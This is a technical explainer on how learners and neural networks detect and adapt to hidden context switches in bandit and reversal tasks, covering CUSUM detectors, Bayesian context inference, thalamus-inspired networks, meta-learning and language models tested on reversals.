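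C-GRAIL's predecessor, GRAIL, could not tell one arrangement of obstacles from another. C-GRAIL can store a different policy, or way of moving, for each combination of object and context. Storing one for every combination the sensors can distinguish would be unmanageable. Ten features that are each present or absent give 1,024 contexts, so six objects would require 6,144 policies. Most would be redundant, because an obstacle far from the target does not affect the movement.

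C-GRAIL therefore begins with a single blank context and ignores the features. It opens a new context for an object only after the robot has become good at reaching that object and then unexpectedly fails. Early failures don't open new contexts, since an untrained robot fails often. Each object has its own list of relevant features, so a feature that matters for one object doesn't have to split the contexts of another.

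To recover some of the lost sharing, the system sometimes tries an existing policy for the same object in the new context, and copies it as a starting point only if it succeeds. On other attempts it trains a new policy from scratch, in case none of the old ones suit. Testing a policy before copying it would avoid the bad copy in the two-arm task. C-GRAIL outperformed versions without context discovery and transfer. However, the robot's sensors could detect the contexts, and the system used failure only to decide when to check them.

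### Detecting a hidden switch

When nothing in the input reveals a switch, a learner can watch for a run of poor results. A standard detector for this is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps a running score G and updates it after every trial:

G = max(0, G + x − k)

Here x is 1 if the pull gave no reward and 0 if it did. The allowance k is the failure rate above which G tends to rise, and the detector raises an alarm when G exceeds a threshold h. In the two-arm task, the preferred arm fails on 20% of pulls before a switch and 80% after it, so a sensible k is 0.5, halfway between the two rates. Each failure then adds 0.5 to G and each success subtracts 0.5, but G never drops below zero.

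With the threshold h set to 1.5, the alarm comes when G reaches 2.0, because G moves in steps of 0.5 and has to exceed h. Before a switch, G falls by 0.3 per trial on average and so stays near zero. After a switch, it rises by 0.3 per trial on average, which takes it to 1.5 in about five trials. The exact average delay from G = 0 is 6.1 trials, since G has to reach 2.0. For example, if the first six pulls after a switch give two failures, a success and three more failures, G goes through 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and the alarm comes on the sixth pull.

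Bad luck can also trigger the alarm. With h = 1.5, a run with no switches produces a false alarm every 560 trials on average. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real switches. Suppose the learner has accurate tables for A and B and changes tables at every alarm, resetting G to zero. Each trial with the wrong table adds 0.6 to its regret:

| Threshold h | Average delay after a switch (trials) | Average time between false alarms (trials) | Approximate regret per 100-trial block |
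|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 30 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 560 | 4.3 |
| 2.5 | 9.4 | 9,090 | 5.7 |

The best threshold depends on how long the blocks last and how different the contexts are. If the arms give rewards 60% and 40% of the time, the detector with h = 1.5 takes 12 trials to flag a switch and raises a false alarm every 41 trials.

The detector also helps correct the stored data. The last trial on which G was zero is a good estimate of when the switch happened, so the learner can move the rewards received since then into the other table.

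CUSUM has two weaknesses in a bandit. It detects only that the current arm has become worse, so the learner still has to explore to find an arm that has improved. An alarm also doesn't identify the new context. If there are only two contexts, the new one must be the other one, but with three or more the learner has to compare its stored strategies with recent rewards, or decide that none of them fits.

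### Inferring which context has returned

Bayesian inference can decide both which known context a learner is in and whether the context is new. The learner assigns a probability to each context it knows and to the possibility of an unfamiliar one, then multiplies each probability by how well that context predicts the latest reward. *Structuring the World*, a review of how people learn the structure of their environment, argues that people have to treat context this way because they rarely know for certain when it has changed or whether they have met it before. The review credits a model by Lloyd and Leslie, among other theories, with explaining when memories of these contexts form and become active.

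Their model needs a starting probability for contexts whose number is unknown. It uses a rule called the Chinese restaurant process, named after an imagined restaurant where each new customer joins a table with a probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, or occasionally starts a new table. If n past trials include n_i in context i, then

probability of returning to context i = n_i / (n + α)

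probability of a new context = α / (n + α)

where α sets how readily the learner creates new contexts. *Compositional clustering in task structure learning* points out that the learner doesn't have to know the number of contexts in advance, and that the rule tends to prefer few contexts over many. Lloyd and Leslie added inertia, so that the current context usually continues.

A small example shows the effect of memory. Suppose the context continues with probability 0.99 on each trial, the learner otherwise applies the rule with α = 1, and it has spent 100 trials in each of A and B. The chance of a switch from A to B on any trial is 0.01 × 100/201, or about 0.005, and the chance of a new context is about 0.00005. Each failure of arm 1 multiplies the odds in favour of B by four. A is still about twice as likely as B after three failures in a row, but after a fourth, B is about twice as likely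 as A and the probability of a new context is below 1%.

If the learner had never met B, its only alternative to A would be a new context with unknown rewards. This new context would start with a lower probability than a remembered B, and it would predict failures less well because the learner would have to allow for every possible reward rate. It would then take seven failures in a row for the new context to become more likely than A. Remembering B therefore saves time both in recognising it and in relearning which arm is best there.

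Exact inference soon becomes impossible, because the learner would have to consider every way of grouping its past trials into contexts. Ten trials already allow 115,975 groupings. Lloyd and Leslie's model instead keeps a single estimate of the current context and revises it by random sampling as rewards arrive. It chooses actions by Thompson sampling, using what it has learned about that context.

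Lloyd and Leslie compared the model with rats choosing between the two arms of a T-shaped maze, and it reproduced several known effects. Rats get faster at reversing when the rewards switch back and forth repeatedly, as a learner that recognises old contexts would. Rats that have trained for longer on the first rule can also reverse faster. A learner that knows the old rule well can tell sooner that it has stopped applying, whereas the effect is puzzling if training only strengthens a habit. Rats that are rewarded only some of the time take longer to adjust, because a missing reward is weaker evidence that the rule has changed.

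Inputs and rewards can also together provide evidence about the context. *Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes* combines a model that infers the context from the features an animal observes with one that infers it from rewards. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, their odds multiply. For example, if a faint light is three times as likely in B as in A, and a failure of arm 1 is four times as likely, observing both makes the odds in favour of B 12 times as high.

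### Networks that infer their own context

The algorithm in *Thalamus*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, adds context inference to an ordinary neural network. It takes its name from a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network has a short list of numbers z, called a task embedding, that turns hidden units up or down through fixed random connections. Gradient descent can therefore reduce an error in two ways, by correcting the weights as usual or by correcting z in the same way:

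embedding update: z ← z − η × (slope of the loss with respect to z)

The algorithm tries the embedding first after a switch:

1. The network learns a task through weight updates while its accuracy rises.
2. If accuracy drops more than 0.1 below its running average, the algorithm freezes the weights and takes a set number of gradient steps on z.
3. If accuracy recovers, the task was probably one that the network already knew, and the network carries on with the new z.
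4. If accuracy doesn't recover, the task is probably new, and the network goes back to weight updates with the z that it has reached.

The two-arm task shows why this is fast. Suppose a learner predicts 0.8 − 0.6z for arm 1 and 0.2 + 0.6z for arm 2, where z = 0 gives the values for A and z = 1 gives those for B. When B arrives, arm 1's average reward drops from 0.8 to 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a loss of half the squared error, each pull of arm 1 closes 10.8% of the distance between z and 1, on average. After seven pulls, z passes 0.5 and the learner switches to arm 2. The learner with one table took 22 pulls and also needed to try arm 2. With z, pulls of arm 1 also raise the estimate for arm 2, because both estimates depend on z. The weights stay the same, so nothing from A is lost.

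*Thalamus* tested the algorithm on a stream of five laboratory tasks from neuroscience, with no labels to identify them. Some of these tasks required opposite answers to the same input. An ordinary recurrent network, which adapted by changing its weights, served as the comparison:

| Measure | Ordinary network | Thalamus |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 23.7 | 3.6 |
| Weight and embedding updates together | 23.7 | 271.6 |
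| Average accuracy | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Share of ten unseen tasks solved | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 0.27 ± 0.14 |

The algorithm changed its weights far less often, but needed about 11 times as many updates in total. Its advantage on unseen tasks was smaller than the variation between runs.

A second test closely resembled a bandit reversal. The network learned to sort three pairs of digits, then saw the images from the first two pairs again with their labels flipped. A fixed network that ignores the context can get the third pair right, but it averages 50% on the other four tasks, so its best possible score is (100 + 4 × 50)/5 = 60%. The paper reports around 59% for other continual-learning methods and 96% for Thalamus. Thalamus had an advantage in this comparison because it adjusted z before each test using a batch of labelled examples from the current task.

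In a further experiment, the network trained on four of the five digit pairs, then reached 91% accuracy on the fifth by changing only z. This suggests that contexts can share some knowledge, since the network had learned weights that z could adapt to a related task. When the researchers used the gentler training settings that usually reduce forgetting, accuracy on the unseen pair dropped to 67%. They propose that conflict between the tasks' weight updates pushes the network to store the differences between tasks in z.

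The trigger would need adjusting for a real bandit, because single rewards are noisy. If a learner averages its last 20 rewards from an arm that pays 80% of the time, that average falls more than 0.1 below 0.8 about 9% of the time, even without a switch. In *Sparks of cognitive flexibility*, Sommers, Thorat and colleagues (2025) built a related system in which adjustable context states direct attention inside an already trained image-recognition network. They tested it on a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning.

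*Rapid context inference in a thalamocortical model using recurrent neural networks* (2024) replaces gradient steps on an embedding with a learning rule closer to biology. The model pairs a network representing the prefrontal cortex with a small group of units representing the mediodorsal thalamus, a brain region closely connected to it. Connections between the two parts strengthen when the units they join are active around the same time, so each thalamic unit comes to respond to the patterns of one context. The thalamic units compete, and the winner suppresses the prefrontal units that its context doesn't need. The model identified contexts within a few trials. As it learned a series of tasks, the thalamic part reduced forgetting and helped with later tasks.

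In *Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise*, Barry and Gerstner (2024) gave each rule its own module in a spiking network, whose units communicate through brief pulses as neurons do. The network received a sequence of images, and a hidden rule determined which images could follow each one. Every module predicted the next image, but only the module with the smallest error updated its connections. Large errors acted as a surprise signal that sped up learning or triggered a switch to another module.

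With five modules and four recurring rules, the network stored the first rule in one module within 500 steps and used others as new rules appeared. The spare module stayed empty. When an old rule returned, the error rose briefly, though less than for an unfamiliar rule, and the network went back to the module that held it. But with more rules than modules, all the modules kept relearning, and the network forgot. Switching between modules also became unreliable when settings tuned for four possible next images were used with only two, or the reverse.

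The network's task was easier than a bandit because it saw the outcome of every step and made no choices. In the two-arm task, letting only the module that best predicts each reward learn from it would fail. In context A, a success of arm 1 fits the module for A, which predicts 0.8, while a failure fits the module for B, which predicts 0.2. The module for A would therefore learn only from successes and the module for B only from failures, so they would separate lucky trials from unlucky ones instead of separating the contexts. A bandit learner has to add up the errors over several trials before choosing which module learns, as CUSUM and Bayesian inference do.

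### How people handle a hidden reversal

Psychologists used to attribute the difficulty of reversals to the effort of suppressing a previously rewarded response. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, a study of macaques, describes a newer account in which the animal has to learn that the task has hidden states and then infer which one it is in. This inference can be very fast when the evidence is good. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* reports that mice adapted on the first trial after a hidden change of context, before they could have learned anything from reward feedback.

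Wang and Halassa (2022), in *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems*, propose that the thalamus selects which strategy the cortex uses. Their example is an American who learns to look right before crossing the road in Britain but should still look left after returning home. An earlier version of their argument, *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (2021), adds that activating only the relevant part of the cortex protects the other parts from overwriting, which is the same idea as a mask.

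Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamic regulation of reinforcement learning strategies across prefrontal-striatal networks*, tested part of this proposal on 32 people in a brain scanner. On each trial, a device pressed one of two patterns of pins against a fingertip, and the participant either pressed a button or did nothing. The right response to each pattern brought a reward 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. Each block had 45 trials, and the right responses swapped between the 20th and 25th trials. Participants knew each block contained a reversal, but not when it would happen.

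The researchers fitted two learning models to the choices. The "model-free" one keeps a value for each pairing of pattern and response and corrects it after each reward, much like the learner with one table. The "model-based" one also represents the task's two opposite rules, and uses recent errors to estimate whether a reversal has happened. The researchers sorted each person's 12 blocks by which model matched their behaviour more closely. After a reversal, accuracy took an average of 5.3 trials to climb back to chance level in model-free blocks and 3.7 in model-based blocks.

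This difference is modest. A wrong choice loses 0.4 rewards on average, so a delay of 1.6 trials means losing only about half a reward per reversal. The sorting probably also exaggerated the difference, because a model that expects reversals switches sooner, which made fast reversals more likely to end up in the model-based group. Wang and colleagues warn that the groups do not represent pure strategies.

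Their circuit model could explain the slower blocks. One part represents the lateral mediodorsal thalamus and infers the context. Each context activates a separate group of units in the orbitofrontal cortex, which stores the values of the responses. When the thalamic part detects a new context after the reversal, it activates a different group, and the old values are preserved. When it doesn't, the old group stays active and learning slowly overwrites its values. A single mechanism that sometimes fails can therefore produce both kinds of behaviour.

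The inference failed mostly when the model had learned the first rule poorly. Random rewards had sometimes left it with only a small difference in value between the right and wrong responses, so the rewards after the reversal did not look very different from those before it. The researchers therefore predicted that people would be more accurate before the reversal in model-based blocks, and found that they were. Similarly, rats can reverse faster after extra training.

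They also found that, after a reversal, patterns of brain activity for the old and new strategies differed more in model-based than in model-free blocks, in all three prefrontal areas they examined. The circuit model predicts this if model-based blocks activate a second representation and model-free blocks alter the first. But the scans measured blood flow in small regions of the brain, not changes in connections, so a smaller difference between patterns doesn't prove that learning overwrote anything. Participants who were less certain of the new rule might show the same result.

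An experiment on two mice provided causal evidence that the mediodorsal thalamus contributes to switching behaviour. Turning it off during feedback in the first eight trials after a reversal delayed the change of behaviour, while turning it off during stable periods had no clear effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show how the thalamus contributes.

These results don't show whether people still had the old strategy, because the first rule never came back. Each block had a single reversal, and the next block began with a new pair of patterns. A second reversal within the block would test the circuit model directly. If the model is right, people should return to the first rule quickly after model-based switching but need to relearn it after model-free switching.

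A task with two opposite rules has the same weakness as the two-arm bandit, because people can work out the first rule by reversing the second. *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity* describes an experiment that avoids this. In it, 22 people learned which of four buttons to press for each of three digits, and the correct buttons changed without warning every 36 to 54 trials. In one session the same three sets of answers kept returning, and in the other every set was new. In both sessions, people chose correctly about 2% of the time just after a change and about 90% of the time some 30 trials later, so the benefit of remembering an old set should show in how quickly they improved between those points.

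## Can a network adapt to a switch without changing its weights?

The networks in the last section chose among strategies that their weights already held. A recurrent network can also work out a new strategy through its activity alone, without changing its weights. Its units carry values from one trial to the next, and these values can record which arm has been giving rewards. Adapting to a switch this way overwrites nothing in the weights, but activity holds little information and fades quickly.

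### Training a network to learn

Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Learning to reinforcement learn* and *RL²* introduced it for bandits and other reinforcement learning tasks in 2016. The first paper extended a method that Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues published in 2001 for tasks where the network sees the right answer after each step.

Learning happens at two levels. At the outer level, gradient descent adjusts the weights over thousands of short bandit episodes, each with newly drawn reward rates, to raise the total reward. The experimenter then freezes the weights, so any further learning happens within an episode. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this arrangement is called RL² because one reinforcement learning algorithm produces another. If the outer training reaches its optimum, the frozen network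 behaves like the strategy that earns the most on average over the range of tasks it trained on.

Each trial of an episode has the same steps:

1. The network receives the arm it last pulled and the reward it got.
2. It combines these with its current activity, called its state, to produce a new state.
3. Its output layer turns the new state into a choice of arm.
4. It pulls that arm, and the result becomes the next trial's input.

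A hand-built network with a single memory unit shows how this works in the two-arm task. Its state m starts at 0.5, and it pulls arm 1 whenever m is at least 0.5. After each trial,

m ← 0.8m + 0.2e

where e is 1 if the trial favoured arm 1 (arm 1 paid, or arm 2 did not) and 0 otherwise. Here is an episode that begins in context B and switches to A after four trials:

| Trial | Context | State before the choice | Arm pulled | Reward | State afterwards |
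|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | B | 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | B | 0.32 | 2 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 | B | 0.26 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | A | 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 6 | A | 0.36 | 2 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 7 | A | 0.49 | 2 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 8 | A | 0.59 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The network changes arms after three failures, and the numbers 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 never change. After a long stay in B, the average state crosses 0.5 on the fourth trial in A, for a regret of about 2.4. The learner with one table of values took 22 trials, partly because its learning rate was lower and partly because it had to try the other arm. In this network, a failure of arm 2 counts as evidence for arm 1. A trained network can learn this shortcut if the arms were always opposites in its training episodes.

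### Results on changing bandits

*Learning to reinforcement learn* trained a network with 48 units on 20,000 episodes of a two-arm bandit, each lasting 100 trials, and tested it on 300 new episodes with its weights frozen. The network had less regret than UCB or Thompson sampling. Without the reward as an input, it performed at chance.

Another of its experiments changed the reward rates during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network had to infer how quickly the rates were changing from its rewards alone. It again had less regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, and less than a learner with the best fixed learning rate. When the researchers fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices, the estimated learning rate was higher in the fast-changing episodes, so the network had learned to adjust how quickly it learned.

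What a network learns this way depends on the tasks it was trained on. Networks trained on bandits whose arms were opposites did very well on similar bandits but worse on bandits with independent arms.

*Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* tested a reversal directly. Its network, RECOLLECT, has a few memory units that update much as in the hand-built example, except that on every trial it recalculates how much of the old state to keep, which was fixed at 0.8 above. It can therefore hold a memory for a long time and then drop it at once.

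One lever paid 75% of the time and the other 25%. In one version of the task, the levers swapped odds after every 100 pulls. In the other, the better lever was drawn at random for each episode. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers turned off learning and exploration and ran 300 more. One example network chose the better lever on 99.8% of pulls in the first version, and another did so on 97.2% in the second. The medians across 20 networks were 99.7% and 94.9%. Mistakes in the random version tended to follow bad luck. The average reward over the three preceding pulls was 0.23 for wrong choices and 0.74 for right ones.

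These networks received a signal at the end of each episode. In the regular version, the median network made 99 wrong pulls with the signal and 3,661 without it, or about one every three episodes compared with 12 per episode. These rates assume 30,000 pulls in total. The paper gives 300,000, but 300 episodes of 100 pulls make 30,000, which also fits the median accuracy of 99.7%. In a smaller example network, the preference changed about four trials after an unsignalled reversal and within one trial after a signalled one.

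Like any task with two arms that always swap, the regular version tests memory only weakly.

A related design fixes the weights in only part of the network. Pemberton, Chadderton and Costa (2024), in *Cerebellar-driven cortical dynamics can enable task acquisition, switching and consolidation*, modelled the cortex as a recurrent network and the cerebellum as a second network that sends it predictions. The model learned to draw straight lines, then to draw them in a "curl field", a force that pushes a moving hand sideways, and then returned to the original task. Versions with fixed recurrent weights recovered the first task much faster than versions whose recurrent weights could all change, and matched macaque data more closely.

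The weights in the cerebellar part still changed, so the model did not learn through activity alone. It learned the new task faster when the two tasks shared all their cerebellar connections, and returned to the first task faster when they shared none. With no sharing and fixed recurrent weights, it performed the first task almost perfectly on the first trial after switching back. It did not when the recurrent weights could change, even though the cerebellar connections were still separate. Pemberton and colleagues averaged their results over only five starting conditions.

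### Recalling a state when a context returns

A state that updates quickly also forgets quickly. In the hand-built network, a trial's influence shrinks by 20% with each later trial, so about 0.00000002% of it remains after 100 trials. Keeping 99% of the state on each trial would preserve 37% of that influence over the same period, but the network would then need 69 trials to change its preference after a switch. Many meta-learned networks also reset their state at the start of every episode. In both cases, the network treats a context that returns after a long absence as new unless what it learned about that context is stored outside its activity.

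Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, added such a store. They used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what enters and leaves its state. At the end of each episode, the network saves its state in a table beside a cue that identifies the context. When a similar cue appears later, the network looks up the closest match and adds the saved state to its current one:

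new state = i × new input + f × previous state + r × recalled state

The gates i, f and r lie between 0 and 1, and the network recalculates them at each step. If the cue is new, the recalled state is zero, as *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (2021) specifies.

When Ritter and colleagues supplied the recalled state as an extra input instead of adding it to the network's current state, performance dropped to chance. A saved state has the same format as the current one, so the rest of the network can use it immediately. The extra input was 50 numbers that were mostly noise because the network had not yet learned to use them.

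Their bandits had ten arms. One arm gave a reward 90% of the time, and each of the others did so 10% of the time. An episode lasted ten trials, and each of ten cues appeared in ten episodes. The pairings of cues with arms changed periodically during training, so the network could not store the pairings in its weights and had to learn to use the table. In one experiment the cues were strings of ten binary digits, and in another they were handwritten characters, drawn differently each time.

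On the first exposure to a character, the network's regret was about the same as that of UCB and Thompson sampling. It was much lower on the second exposure and kept falling on later ones, until the network outperformed both algorithms. The weights were frozen during these tests, so the improvement came from the table. Without the table, the same network had as much regret on later exposures as on the first.

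If a learner without memory tried the ten arms in random order and recognised the best one as soon as it found it, it would make 4.5 wrong pulls on average, for a regret of 3.6 out of a possible 8. A learner with perfect recall would have zero regret.

In another experiment, a network had to find a hidden goal on a grid of 16 squares. After one exposure to a cue, it went almost straight to the goal when the cue appeared again.

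All of these tasks gave the network a cue for what to look up and marked the end of each episode, which was its signal to save. When the context is hidden, the network has neither. Ritter and colleagues suggest using the network's own state as the cue, which would let it gather evidence over several trials before a lookup. A wrong match would then bring back the wrong strategy.

A network may not need a separate memory store if the context is signalled and all contexts are known during training. *Contextual Control without Memory Growth in a Context-Switching Task* (2026) used one recurrent state for all contexts and adjusted it to the current context. This did about as well as the best alternative that used extra memory.

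### Old examples in a prompt

A large language model can also adapt with its weights frozen, by using examples in its prompt. This is usually called "in-context learning", where "context" means the text of the prompt. Unlike a recurrent state, the prompt keeps every past trial word for word until it runs out of room. But the model has to work out which trials still apply. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* points out that old records can become misleading after a change and useful again when an earlier condition returns.

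Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, measured how much outdated examples interfere. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a number y from two inputs x₁ and x₂. Each prompt listed worked examples of one function, which was either linear or quadratic:

linear: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

quadratic: y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²) / √3

The weights w₁ and w₂ were new for every prompt, so the model had to infer them from the examples. Each test prompt had up to 20 examples of one type, then up to 20 of the other, after which the model had to make a prediction of the second type.

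With more than two quadratic examples and no linear ones, the error was almost always close to zero. Putting linear examples first raised the error, and more of them raised it further. Adding quadratic examples lowered it again, but each one helped less than the last, and more were needed after a long run of linear examples. The same pattern appeared when the order was reversed.

Models that trained on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest after a switch from linear to quadratic examples. Models that saw both types in random order throughout recovered least. Models that began with linear functions and then saw both types in random order came in between.

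The sequential models' advantage may have come largely from forgetting. Their error was much higher when the switch went from quadratic to linear examples, which Rød and colleagues describe as a form of catastrophic forgetting. A model that has partly lost the ability to fit linear functions would be less easily misled by linear examples. Models trained on the other two schedules handled both directions about equally well.

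None of the models had been trained on prompts containing a switch, which may explain why they adapted poorly. In contrast, the meta-learned bandit networks had been trained on changing rewards, and the outer training could reward them for dropping old evidence. Rød and colleagues also caution that their results come from small models on artificial tasks.

Interference also affects larger models. Rød and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Eric Coleman and colleagues on Vicuna-13B, a chat model with 13 billion weights. It answered every question correctly when each short story had its own prompt, but only about 75% when the prompt held eight stories. Summarising the older stories did not help. Deleting them did, but as with any sliding window, the model could no longer use what was deleted.

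### Language models in reversal tasks

Tests of language models on reversals have given mixed results. *CogJev* (2026) gave several models a bandit in which the better arm changed from time to time. Between the first five trials after a reversal and trials 15 to 19, the rate of choosing the new better arm rose from 42.0% to 91.3% for Intern, from 36.7% to 85.0% for Jev and from 55.3% to 82.7% for Nox. Four other models still chose it only 42.7% to 55.0% of the time in trials 15 to 19, about as often as random choice would.

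An eighth model, Minitaur, chose the same arm on all 800 trials. The probability it gave that arm varied between 56% and 93%, so it did respond to the rewards, but a test that recorded only its choices would have missed this.

Centaur is a language model that researchers trained on human choices in psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a two-armed bandit whose arms swapped rewards at trial 50. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the previously better arm, and in some runs it didn't shift at all, although its training data included a task with several reversals. The paper also shows that a model that mostly repeats the last choice can predict people's choices in this task reasonably well. Predicting a person's next choice from their own record is therefore a much easier test than adapting to a reversal.

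Some language models rarely switch arms even when the rewards stay fixed. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek on 100-trial bandits. When both arms paid 25% of the time, the models at their least random settings chose one arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. When one arm paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, DeepSeek switched arms after only 2% of failures. At that rate, it would take 50 failures on average to leave an arm that had become worse. A long run of failures might make it leave sooner, but the experiment included no reversal.

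Other switching tasks suit language models better. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, described earlier. Every model except DeepSeek beat the human participants, and their scores approached those of an optimal strategy. Players learn after every card whether the match was right, so a single error after a run of successes is strong evidence that the rule has changed, unlike a single failure in a bandit.

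*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) found that, in a reversal task, models changed all their responses at once after a single error in some sessions and relearned each response separately in others. People showed the same two patterns.

### Learning in text or in weights

A deployed language model can adapt through its text, its weights or both. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, compared these options by their regret. Their learner repeatedly picks a prompt and an adapter, which is a small set of added weights like those in LoRA, from a list prepared in advance. Its loss, minus the loss of the best single pair used throughout, splits into three parts:

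excess loss = selection regret + family restriction + state effect

Selection regret is the loss from not picking the best option on the learner's own list. Family restriction is the loss from a list that leaves out better options. The state effect covers what earlier choices leave behind, such as files a coding agent has edited, and it can be positive or negative.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a 9-billion-weight model that turned 1,034 questions into database queries. The full list had 24 pairs, made from six prompts and four settings of the weights (the original model and three adapters). The best pair failed on about 300 questions. These are the extra failures for each kind of learner:

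| What the learner could choose | Selection regret | Family restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 8.9 | 51.3 | 60.2 |
| Prompts and adapters | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |

The learner that could change only the text had the lower selection regret because it had fewer options to search, but even its best prompt failed on 351 questions. Choosing only among adapters gave a total of 19.7. The gap between that and choosing from the full list was less than twice its standard error, and it disappeared when every learner had four options. The text-only learner still did worse with four options.

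The questions were independent, so the state effect was zero in this test. In simulations where mixing options was harmful, a learner that drew a new option every round had an excess loss of 590 over 4,096 rounds, while one that rarely switched had 149. When mixing was helpful, switching often worked better.

These figures show how much each kind of adaptation can achieve, but they are weak evidence about forgetting. Every option existed before the test, so choosing one never overwrote another. The learner was compared with the single best pair, as in static regret, and no context came back. It also saw how every option on its list would have done on each question, whereas a bandit learner sees only the result of the option it chose.

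### The weights can still forget

Freezing the weights protects them from interference, but the outer training that sets them uses ordinary gradient descent, which can still cause it. If that training covers one family of tasks and then another, the network can lose its ability to learn the first family, as the sequential models did with linear functions. A language model can lose such an ability through further fine-tuning. The bandit networks in *Learning to reinforcement learn* avoided the problem because every episode drew a new task at random, which mixed the tasks throughout training.

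Later training can also change how readily a model switches. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models on 9 million puzzle games played by an ideal Bayesian player, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on the outcomes. When games that called for a switch of rule were rare, reinforcement learning made the models rely more on their original expectations. When the frequency of these games was near the threshold for learning to switch, each run learned to switch for every rule or for none. With four to eight times the original training budget, models could learn a switch that they never learned with the original budget. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the actions that a model tries and succeeds with, so a model that almost never switches has almost no chance to learn that switching works.
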